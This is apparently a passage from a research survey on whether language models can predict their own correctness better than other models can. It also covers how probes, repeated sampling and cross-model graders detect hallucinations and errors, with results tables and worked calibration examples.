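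A model that knows more than others about its own correctness would have what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. For a model, the private state might be how strongly it recalls a fact. The usual test is whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model predicts it from the same evidence.

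### Two large models predict each other's answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test on two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Each model answered MMLU questions, and a separate model that had the answer key marked the answers. The researchers then trained each model on about 10,000 marked examples, once to predict whether its own answers were correct and once to predict whether the other model's were. The prediction was the probability of the word "yes", a variant of P(True). They tested the trained models on about 3,500 other questions.

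In one version, the predictor saw the question and the response. This version favours whichever model knows more, because it can compare the response with its own knowledge. In the other version, the predictor saw only the question and had to estimate whether the named model would answer correctly.

| Predictor and model predicted | Accuracy, question only | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, with response | ECE | AUROC |
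|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 83.1% | 0.029 | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.025 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 82.8% | 0.027 | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.025 | 0.784 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 78.2% | 0.028 | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.029 | 0.875 |
| Llama predicts Llama | 77.6% | 0.028 | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.029 | 0.788 |

Calibration was good in every case, and it made no difference whether a model was predicting the correctness of its own answers or the other model's. Before training on marked examples, Llama's P(True) for its own answers had an ECE of 0.200, so the training improved calibration far more than the choice of which model graded.

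Accuracy is a poor measure of the question-only predictors because Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so a predictor that always said "yes" would do about as well as the trained ones. AUROC is more informative. From the question alone, Qwen beat Llama by 0.031 at predicting whether Qwen would answer correctly and by 0.006 at predicting whether Llama would. Qwen's larger lead on its own results could reflect a little self-knowledge or chance. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022, with a small advantage for one model and none for the other.

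When the predictors saw the response, the pattern reversed. Qwen led Llama by 0.054 on its own answers and by 0.087 on Llama's. The model with more knowledge was the better grader, regardless of which model had written the answer.

Training might overwrite a private signal, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models predict their own and one another's correctness without training. The table compares each grader's AUROC on its own answers with its average AUROC on the other four models' answers.

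| Grader | Own answers | Other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.633 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.717 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.827 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.587 | 0.685 |

Three of the five models did worse at grading their own answers than other models' answers, although some models' answers may be easier to judge. Only Mistral did clearly better on its own, and it was close to guessing on the other models' answers. Qwen3 8B was the best grader for all five models, including itself, so using it would have worked better than self-grading for the other four.

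### A predictor trained on several models' records

If a model has no special insight into its own answers, there is no need to train a separate correctness predictor from each model. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3 8B, which they call a generalized correctness model, on the marked answers of eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each example included the name of the model that wrote the answer.

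Eight copies of Qwen3 8B, each trained on one model's record, served as a comparison, using the same total number of examples and training steps. On MMLU, the general predictor was 2.2 percentage points more accurate on average than these separate predictors, and its AUROC was 0.866 against their 0.825. Average ECE was nearly the same (0.024 against 0.026), since the separate predictors were already well calibrated.

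The next table compares the general predictor with other ways of predicting four models' results. The general predictor's training data contained no answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3 32B.

| Model predicted | Alternative predictor | Alternative: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | General predictor: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Its own P(True), untrained | 79.8%, 0.200, 0.584 | 82.2%, 0.025, 0.849 |
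| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B trained on its own record | 81.4%, 0.035, 0.835 | 83.4%, 0.021, 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini | Qwen3 8B trained on Phi's record | 78.7%, 0.026, 0.853 | 80.0%, 0.017, 0.876 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B trained on the 32B model's record | 87.3%, 0.022, 0.876 | 87.1%, 0.029, 0.877 |

In the comparison most relevant to self-grading, Qwen3 8B predicted its own correctness better after training on eight models' records than after training on its own record alone.

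The team removed parts of the general predictor's input to find out what it relies on. Given only the question, it predicted Llama 3.1 8B's results with 72.0% accuracy. Adding the letter of the chosen answer raised this to 78.9%, and adding the full response raised it to 82.0%, so the wording of a response carries information beyond the answer. When the predictor saw the question and the letter but not the name of the model that answered, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, so it made some use of each model's record.

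Calibration did not carry over well to a different dataset. When Xiao and colleagues applied the MMLU predictor to TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, about the same as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. As in Afrin and Shihab's tests, a small sample of marked answers from the new task improved calibration. Rescaling the probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced ECE to 0.031.

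### How agreement between models can hide private knowledge

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can miss private knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their experiments, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An outside predictor can therefore do well by estimating whether its own model would answer correctly.

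Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 550 | 100 |
| A is wrong | 100 | 250 |

A predictor given all of B's results and none of A's could predict that A gets the same result as B on every question. It would be correct on 800 of the 1,000 questions.

Now suppose A's own predictor is correct on 640 of the 800 questions where the models agree and on 120 of the 200 where they disagree. A predictor built from B estimates general difficulty slightly better and is correct on 660 of the 800, but on only 100 of the 200. Both are correct on 760 questions overall, so the totals don't show that A's predictor uses information about A that B's lacks.

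Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared predictors on the questions where exactly one of the two models was right. They used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Each probe used a model's activations at the last word of a question, before any answer existed, to predict whether that model or another would answer correctly. To predict Llama's results, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on Qwen's and Gemma's.

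The team trained every probe on all kinds of questions and limited only the test to disagreements. Training on disagreements would have invalidated the comparison, because A is right on those questions exactly when B is wrong. A probe could have learned to predict B's success from B's activations, then reversed that prediction to get A's result without any information about A.

### A small advantage on facts and none in mathematics

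The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). Across all questions, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its correctness better than other models' activations did. Probes on Gemma's activations were often the best outside predictors of the other models' correctness.

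On the disagreements, each model's own activations were better than the best outside activations at predicting whether its factual answers were correct. The difference was statistically significant for all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. In mathematics, the outside activations did as well or better.

The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5%, which appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

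share of gap closed = (AUROC of own probe − AUROC of outside probe) / (1 − AUROC of outside probe)

When Qwen3 32B was added as a possible source for the outside probes, the shares for the three smaller models ranged from 3.2% to 6.8%. The corresponding AUROC gains were only 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were significant. These numbers imply that probes trained on a model's own activations had an AUROC of roughly 0.50 to 0.57, so they predicted its success on these questions barely better than chance. Choosing each model's best layer instead of averaging over layers gave larger gains, up to 0.081.

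The test may also exaggerate the advantage. An outside probe is trained on data where the two models usually succeed together. If B's activations contain a signal of B's own success, the probe will learn to treat that signal as evidence that A succeeds, which leads to wrong predictions when only one of them does. Some of the outside probes seem to have scored slightly below 0.5, as this would predict. Part of the gap may therefore come from B's private signal lowering the outside probe's score, rather than from A's private signal raising the score of A's own probe. Models would still carry private signals in that case, but the strength of those signals would be hard to estimate.

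Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual advantage comes from retrieving memories. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if trying to recall a fact leaves traces while the model processes the question. Two models may have seen different facts in training, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem is largely visible in the problem itself. The MATH result is based on at least 2,500 disagreements per pair of models. The GSM1K result is weaker evidence because it is based on only 142 to 216.

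### What the two studies settle together

The two results are compatible. Xiao and colleagues scored their predictors on all questions, where agreement between models can hide a small amount of private knowledge that a model has about its own correctness. They did not report results for the questions that only one of Qwen and Llama answered correctly. Their study shows that a model has little or no practical advantage in predicting its own results on an ordinary mix of questions, but it doesn't rule out private knowledge.

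The methods also differ in how well they can detect a private signal. Xiao and colleagues' predictors receive text, but a model trained to predict itself still processes the question with much the same network that produced the answer, so it could use any private signal that arises there. However, training favors whichever signal predicts best, and general difficulty may be a stronger one. A probe reads the activations directly, so it can find information that would never appear in the model's verdict.

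The probes are given only the question, so they measure whether a model is likely to know the answer. A grader has to judge a particular answer, and seeing that answer helps much more than the private advantage Ashuach and colleagues found. Qwen2.5-72B's AUROC for Llama's results rose from 0.753 to 0.875 when it could read Llama's responses. A grader with better knowledge of the subject will therefore usually be more useful than one with slightly better access to the answering model's memory.

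#### Confidence without correctness

A private signal can also reflect what a model believes instead of what is true. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for stated confidence before training and 0.73 for a trained probe.

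The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on less similar questions it followed how consistently the model chose the same option, right or wrong. For instance, when Qwen3.5 9B answered medical questions on new topics, its confidence correlated at 0.94 with this consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy. The model was badly overconfident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

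Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any question, but it learns its success rate on a topic from a record of past results, much as an outside observer would. This may also explain why the general predictor's probabilities failed on TriviaQA, since it had learned from results on other questions.

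Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated belief from truth more directly by collecting correct answers that a model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently accepted, in mathematics and in questions about films. Lu then built a simple classifier using only correctness labels from one subject and tested it on the other. In both subjects and all four models, the classifier tended to rank the accepted wrong answers above the rejected correct ones, with an AUROC for this mistaken ordering of 0.57 to 0.87. A grader that relied on such a signal would be most misleading about the wrong answers its model firmly believes. Because Lu selected confident judgements, the results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

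### Evidence from larger models

Ashuach and colleagues repeated their test with Qwen3 32B. The model's own activations gave a significant advantage on TriviaQA (0.022) and HotpotQA (0.015), but not on Mintaka or MATH. The factual advantage therefore isn't limited to the smallest models, though the largest models in use have far more than 32 billion parameters.

Researchers usually can't read the activations of commercial models, so they test those models through the models' own reports. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* covers 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers asked each model whether it could answer a question before it made an attempt. They then compared pairs of models to see whether, when one said "yes" and the other said "no", the one that said "yes" did better.

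Differences in confidence between models barely tracked differences in performance. The average rank correlation was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, where the average over all pairs was 0.072. The correlation on MATH came from pairs of one reasoning model and one model without reasoning training. The reasoning models often solved the problem before reporting whether they could solve it, which is useful to an operator but requires no special access to their own abilities.

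In six of seven tests, the average yes-or-no judgement across models predicted a given model's correctness better than 20 repeated judgements by that model. These tests measured stated confidence, so the largest models might still have private signals that don't reach their answers.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found a similar result with newer models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, they asked 12 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, one of which measured performance across MMLU subjects. Even when models saw the exact questions, their predictions correlated at only 0.43 with their own results. Their results correlated more strongly with the average of what other models predicted about themselves (0.62) and with those models' actual results (0.83).

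This is weak evidence against private knowledge of correctness, because only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to one model, so there was little such knowledge to find. The other evaluations, which covered behaviour such as flattery and breaking rules, left more room for self-knowledge. But across all nine evaluations, a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour barely better than other models' behaviour (correlations of 0.27 and 0.25). The largest models had no detectable advantage in predicting themselves.

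Other research on models' knowledge of their own behaviour is divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its choices help to predict its later behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same evidence about each model's behaviour, neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further objection to positive results, which is that models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. If that explains a model's advantage in predicting itself, a closely related model should have most of the same advantage.

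## Detecting hallucinations in a model's own text and in others'

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a language model has made up. It may be false, like an invented court case or a wrong birth year, or it may have no support in the document that the model should be summarising. False statements of fact are harder for a model to detect in its own text, because the gap in knowledge that caused the error can also prevent the model from detecting it. For example, a model that hasn't learned a minor chemist's birth year may write "1934" because the year is plausible. If it is then asked to check the sentence without access to a source, it has no new information to check it against.

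When a model writes the wrong year for an event, it may have been guessing, or it may have learned the wrong year in training. A guess is likely to change from one attempt to the next, and the model's activations may show signs that it doesn't know the year. A wrong year learned in training will probably come out the same every time. A second model that knows the right year could correct the error in either case, but a self-check has a realistic chance of catching it only if the model was guessing.

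### Asking a model whether a sentence is false

The simplest way to detect hallucinations is to ask a model whether a text contains any. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase 26,803 true sentences and then make each one false by changing a single key phrase, such as a musician's origin from Scotland to Ireland. The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation. It detected 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it first reasoned in writing. With reasoning, it also wrongly flagged 11% of the true sentences, up from about 4%. GPT-4 Turbo's detection rates were almost identical, and Llama 3.1 70B's were 52.4% and 68.5%.

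These models are now old, and the false sentences were ones the model wrote on request, not natural hallucinations. When the researchers blanked out the changed phrase and had a model fill the gap, it chose the same false phrase only 3.17% of the time. Kadotani and colleagues point out that this is above the chance rate of 0.775%, but it also means the model would nearly always have written something else. They also did not test the models on one another's sentences.

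When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote out its reasoning, it caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects with more Wikipedia page views (rank correlation 0.57 across 20 groups of sentences). Both results fit the idea that a model misses more errors on subjects it knows less about.

### Natural errors in long answers

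Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, studied errors that models made without being told to. They asked five open models for long, detailed answers about medicine, law, history, famous people and research papers. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, places, quantities and citations in each answer, which the study calls entities, and searched the web for evidence for each one. An entity counted as hallucinated if Claude found it wrong or could not verify it.

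The labels are useful but noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In a separate test, Claude found 80.6% of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unaltered entities.

The team first quoted sentences from two Llama models' answers back to them in a follow-up message and asked whether each sentence contained a hallucination. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for sentences from long answers. Training the models for this task helped only slightly. In other experiments, placing an answer in the model's own turn made the model trust it too much. That probably wasn't the main problem here, because this follow-up format worked better than the others the team tried.

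Probes did much better. A probe scores every token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's activations near its final layers, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. This makes sense because an error often sits in one place, such as the last digits of a year. The simplest probes leave the model unchanged. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added inside the model.

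Probes with adapters reached an AUROC on long factual answers of 0.89 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the correct entities, they caught 68% and 72% of the hallucinated ones, which is still too weak for many uses. When the 70B model stopped answering short factual questions as soon as its probe flagged a hallucination, the accuracy of its answers rose from 28% to 50%. But it attempted only 19% of the questions instead of 76%, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 21% to about 10%.

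### Five models' probes on one another's text

The probes can also detect hallucinations in other models' text. Obeso and colleagues trained an adapter probe for each of the five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B) on that model's own labelled answers, and ran every probe on the answers of all five. AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on a model's own text.

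Model size accounted for much of the variation. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text, and every probe did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a small model hasn't learned and so can't verify.

To see whether a model has any advantage on its own text, one has to remove both effects of size. For two models, A and B, this comparison does so, provided that the effects simply add up:

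own-text advantage = [(A's probe on A + B's probe on B) − (A's probe on B + B's probe on A)] / 2

The AUROCs in the next table are invented, but they follow the pattern that Obeso and colleagues describe.

| Probe | Small model's text | Large model's text |
|---|---|---|
| On the small model | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| On the large model | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Every score on another model's text is within 0.03 of the scores on a model's own text, and the own-text advantage is (1.76 − 1.76) / 2 = 0. The published pattern is therefore compatible with no advantage, and the typical advantage can't be much above 0.04. Any advantage also matters less than model size. If larger models' probes do better on every text, a large model's probe checks a small model's answers better than the small model's own probe does.

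The effect of size may be partly an artefact. Obeso and colleagues note that a larger model has more adapter weights to train. The two Llama models also supplied 8,000 labelled long answers each, while the other three supplied 2,000 each, so the probes for those three may have learned from less data.

A later experiment on short trivia answers does suggest a small own-text advantage. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained detectors on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters and on Gemma 3 12B, training each detector only on its own model's answers. Most detectors did best on their own model's answers. The formula above gives a positive result for any pair of models where both detectors do this, whatever the models' sizes. Even so, the detector on Qwen3 32B, the largest model, was usually the best one for any model's answers.

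That advantage need not come from private knowledge. Each detector was trained on only one model's answers, so it may have learned what that model's mistakes tend to look like. *HACK* (2025) likewise reports that a probe trained on examples specific to one model caught that model's hallucinations better than a probe trained on general examples. Obeso and colleagues separated the two explanations for one model, Mistral Small 24B. Its probe did about as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's text as when trained on Mistral's own text, with differences of at most 0.02. In mathematics, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a detector trained only on text by GPT-4o-mini also worked on text by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B.

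A detector's performance can drop far more on a new task than on text from a new model. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a detector on two of three subjects (trivia, school mathematics and medical questions) and tested it on the third, with Gemma 3 12B both writing and checking the answers. AUROC was 0.63 on trivia and about 0.52, close to guessing, on each of the other two. Some detectors do transfer to new tasks, as the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on factual text reached 0.88 on competition mathematics.

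### Checking an answer against a source

A grader needs less knowledge of its own when it is given the relevant facts. In many systems, a model answers from retrieved documents, and the grader has to decide whether those documents support the answer. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave this task to an observer model, which reads the documents, the question and another model's answer but writes nothing. A probe on the observer's activations estimates the probability that some part of the answer is unsupported. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used a similar setup.

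The test set contained 2,700 answers by six models, and human annotators had found unsupported content in 34.9% of them. AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one, a small gain for more than four times the size, perhaps because the task requires comparing two texts rather than recalling facts. Excluding all answers by one of the six models from the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02.

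Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the same observers directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported. AUROC fell to between 0.42 and 0.73, and the smallest observer almost never answered "yes". The observers had not written the answers, so bias toward their own text can't explain the drop. Much of the Llama models' weakness in judging their own long answers may therefore come from being asked for a verdict at all. If so, it would also appear when they check another model's text.

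Rathmayr and colleagues are among the few to report calibration for detectors of this kind. ECE was between 0.07 and 0.09 on the whole test set and as high as 0.12 on a single type of task. This calibration holds only near the overall hallucination rate of 35%. For two models that hallucinated in about 10% of their answers, the F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 fell to 0.40, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 overall. Part of that drop occurs because false alarms lower F1 more when there are few real errors to find. But a detector used on a more reliable model is still likely to overestimate the probability of hallucination until someone readjusts its probabilities.

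Pooled results can also overstate how well a detector works. The types of task in this test set have different error rates, so a detector can get a good overall score partly by recognising the task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found this problem in ReDeEP, an earlier detector that reads the activations of the model that wrote the text. On Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP's AUROC within each task was 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for descriptions of data. The observer probes scored between 0.77 and 0.88 on the same three tasks.

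### How repeated sampling finds errors

Repeated sampling needs neither a probe nor a second grader with its own knowledge. It rests on the idea that a model which is making something up will make up something different next time. The best-known version, semantic entropy, works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Obeso and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "in 1934" and "it was 1934" count as one. Another model, here GPT-4.1, usually makes this judgement.
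3. Take the share p of the samples in each group and calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p.
4. Treat high entropy as a warning.

If seven of ten samples give 1934, two give 1936 and one gives 1941, the entropy is 0.80. It is zero if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. To check a name or date in a long answer, the researcher cuts the text just before it, has the model continue from there ten times, and compares the continuations.

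The second model only compares the meanings of the answers and does not judge whether they are true, so the method depends entirely on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text.

The table compares the AUROC of semantic entropy with that of the adapter probes, which Obeso and colleagues trained on labelled text from all five models.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, sampling | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, sampling | Llama 3.3 70B, probe |
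|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Sampling works well on short trivia answers and poorly on long ones. In a long answer, a model can continue a sentence in several acceptable ways, so variation is a weaker sign of error. Sampling was also less effective for the larger model on all four tests, although that model's probe was as good or better. The larger model likely repeats its mistakes more consistently, which makes them harder to detect by sampling. Probes also need much less computation. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* reports that a probe on a single answer performed about as well as methods that need many samples, while using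 up to 100 times less.

### Models that agree with themselves and are wrong

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested agreement among a model's own samples as a measure of confidence. In the main study, 53 participants from a graduate computer science course gave hard questions to three models in the GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement correlated with the correctness of the most common answer in every comparison, but the correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.59.

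Ding then ran a smaller check on three Claude models, using 48 of the science questions and ten samples for each. These are the results on the science questions for the middle and top models of each family:

| Model | Most common answer correct | ECE of agreement | Wrong when at least 80% of samples agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 0.30 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 0.24 | 20% |
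| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 0.35 | 36% |

In both families, the top model had higher self-agreement than the other model and was worse calibrated. Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean agreement of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.58, and this gap accounts for nearly all of its ECE.

Ding describes the Claude figures as only exploratory. The accuracy gap between Opus and Sonnet is about two questions out of 48. Ding could not control the randomness of the sampling or confirm that the samples were independent, and the models reasoned internally even when asked for a direct answer. A few of the benchmark's listed answers may also be wrong, which would make some correct answers look like confident errors. The GPT-4.1 result is firmer, with 182 science questions. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.18 lower for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1 mini (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31).

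More samples would not have solved the problem, because they give a more precise estimate of how often a model repeats an answer but no new evidence about whether the answer is true. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran it, even though their prompts differed.

Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. Ding presented 48 questions with the options in three different orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. A model can therefore choose the same letter repeatedly partly because of its position in the list. Sampling one fixed prompt fifty times will not reveal this, but shuffling the options between samples would reveal some of it.

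### What a second model could add

A second model can catch an error that the first one repeats every time, unless it shares the error. GPT-4.1 and the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict.

The hallucination probes give indirect evidence that a second model would help. On long factual answers, they beat repeated sampling by 0.17 to 0.19 in AUROC, and using a probe on another model's text typically lowered AUROC by no more than 0.04. So a second model's probe would probably still find more errors than repeatedly sampling the model that wrote the answer. But these figures are averages over all errors, including those that sampling catches. A direct test would keep only the claims on which all of the writing model's samples agree, and compare how well that model and a second model separate the true claims from the false ones.

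The trivia test in the table above only partly tests for consistent errors. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly five times out of five or wrongly five times out of five, but the wrong answers could differ from one another. On Llama 3.3 70B's answers, sampling had an AUROC of 0.81 and the model's own probe had 0.98. Some errors that sampling missed could therefore be detected inside the model that made them, without a second model. This result may not extend to errors that a model firmly believes, since these also misled the classifiers in Lu's experiments.

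## How model family and task difficulty affect the checking of solutions

A second model is most useful when it catches errors that the first model would repeat. How often it does so may depend on how closely related the two models are and how hard the task is. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from nine benchmarks and grade one another's solutions. Most of the results concern the 21 models that were further trained as assistants or reasoners. The other 16 are base models, trained only to predict text.

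The team compared how each model graded its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as separate families here, although one developer made both. The grader reasoned in writing before calling each solution correct or incorrect. The prompt described every solution as a "student's answer", never as the grader's own, so any difference between the three settings has to come from what the solutions contained.

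### Verifier gain

The accuracy of a grader's verdicts can be misleading, because a grader that accepts everything is right as often as the solver but improves nothing. Lu and colleagues instead consider a solver that keeps producing solutions until the grader accepts one, and ask how much more often the accepted solution is correct:

verifier gain = accuracy of accepted solutions − solver's accuracy

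Let a be the solver's accuracy, t the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts, and f the false positive rate. Then:

accuracy of accepted solutions = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of the correct solutions. If the grader also accepts 40% of the incorrect ones (a false positive rate of 0.4), 77% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 17 percentage points. Halving the false positive rate to 0.2 raises the gain to 27 points. Two other solvers are included in the table.

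| Solver's accuracy | Correct solutions accepted | False positive rate | Accuracy of accepted solutions | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

To check the measure, the team ran the procedure on 144 pairs of smaller models, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and verifier gain matched improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three. The measure uses yes-or-no verdicts, so it doesn't test calibration directly.

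### Self-checking gains least

Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checks by models in the same family, and most from checks by other families. Better solvers were more accurate graders in all three settings, but they did not gain more from checking themselves. They accepted a larger share of wrong solutions than weaker solvers did when the solutions were their own or came from their family, and a slightly smaller share when the solutions came from other families.

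Graders accepted more of a solver's errors when the two models wrote similar solutions, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

Differences in solver strength may partly explain these results, which Lu and colleagues interpret as models favouring their own kind of reasoning. A strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong solver, whereas its average across families includes some very weak ones. In the table above, the same grader, with a false positive rate of 0.2 for every solver, has a gain of 0.36 with the weakest solver but only 0.08 with the strongest, which is already right 90% of the time and so has little room to improve.

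This can't explain the higher false positive rates, which depend only on the wrong solutions. Those rates may be higher because strong solvers make mistakes that are harder to see.

### Strong solvers make less obvious mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models grade one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. To compare solvers fairly, they calculated false positive rates only on problems that every solver got wrong at least once.

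The graders were much more likely to accept wrong solutions from stronger solvers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by Qwen3 32B. Nearly all the graders showed the same trend in all three subjects. The graders accepted most correct solutions, and the strength of the solver made much less difference there.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 mini search the incorrect solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. Stronger solvers made fewer of these surface errors. Their incorrect solutions were more often coherent arguments that went wrong early, for example by overlooking a case. A grader that reads such an argument step by step may find no error in any single step.

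A high false positive rate on a strong model's own solutions is weak evidence of favouritism, because other graders also miss strong solvers' errors. A fairer test compares how the model grades its own errors with how it grades those of an equally strong model from another family. Roytburg and colleagues came close to this test with their stricter control for accuracy, and the evidence of favouritism was fairly solid only for Qwen2.5 72B.

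Some evidence suggests that similarity between grader and solver matters beyond the solver's strength. Lu and colleagues measured how easily each grader could predict each solver's text compared with the average grader, which removes most of the differences between solvers. Graders still accepted more errors in text they found unusually predictable, and verifier gain across families still fell. Differences between graders could explain part of this, since the adjustment doesn't remove them.

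### Whether reasoning models have already checked their work

Self-checking gave almost no gain for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which reason at length, but some gain for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so another check adds little. They found at least one phrase such as "let me check", "wait" or "that's wrong" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

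Checking during solving could also raise the false positive rate without any favouritism. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 first drafts are wrong, and the model can recognise 25 of those errors. If it submits the drafts unchanged and grades them later, it accepts 15 of the 40 errors, a false positive rate of 0.375. If it corrects the 25 errors before submitting, only the 15 it can't recognise remain, and it accepts all of them, a false positive rate of 1. Its ability to recognise errors is the same in both cases, but its final solutions are much better in the second.

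This account fits Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot for errors in their own text. It fits the comparison of Qwen models before and after post-training less well. Post-training raised solving accuracy by an average of 35.4% for Qwen3 and 8.2% for Qwen2.5. In both families, it also raised the false positive rate on a model's own solutions and lowered the gain from self-checking. But the post-trained Qwen2.5 models almost never wrote the phrases that signal a check, so the change in those models must have another cause. Perhaps better solvers make mistakes that are harder to spot.

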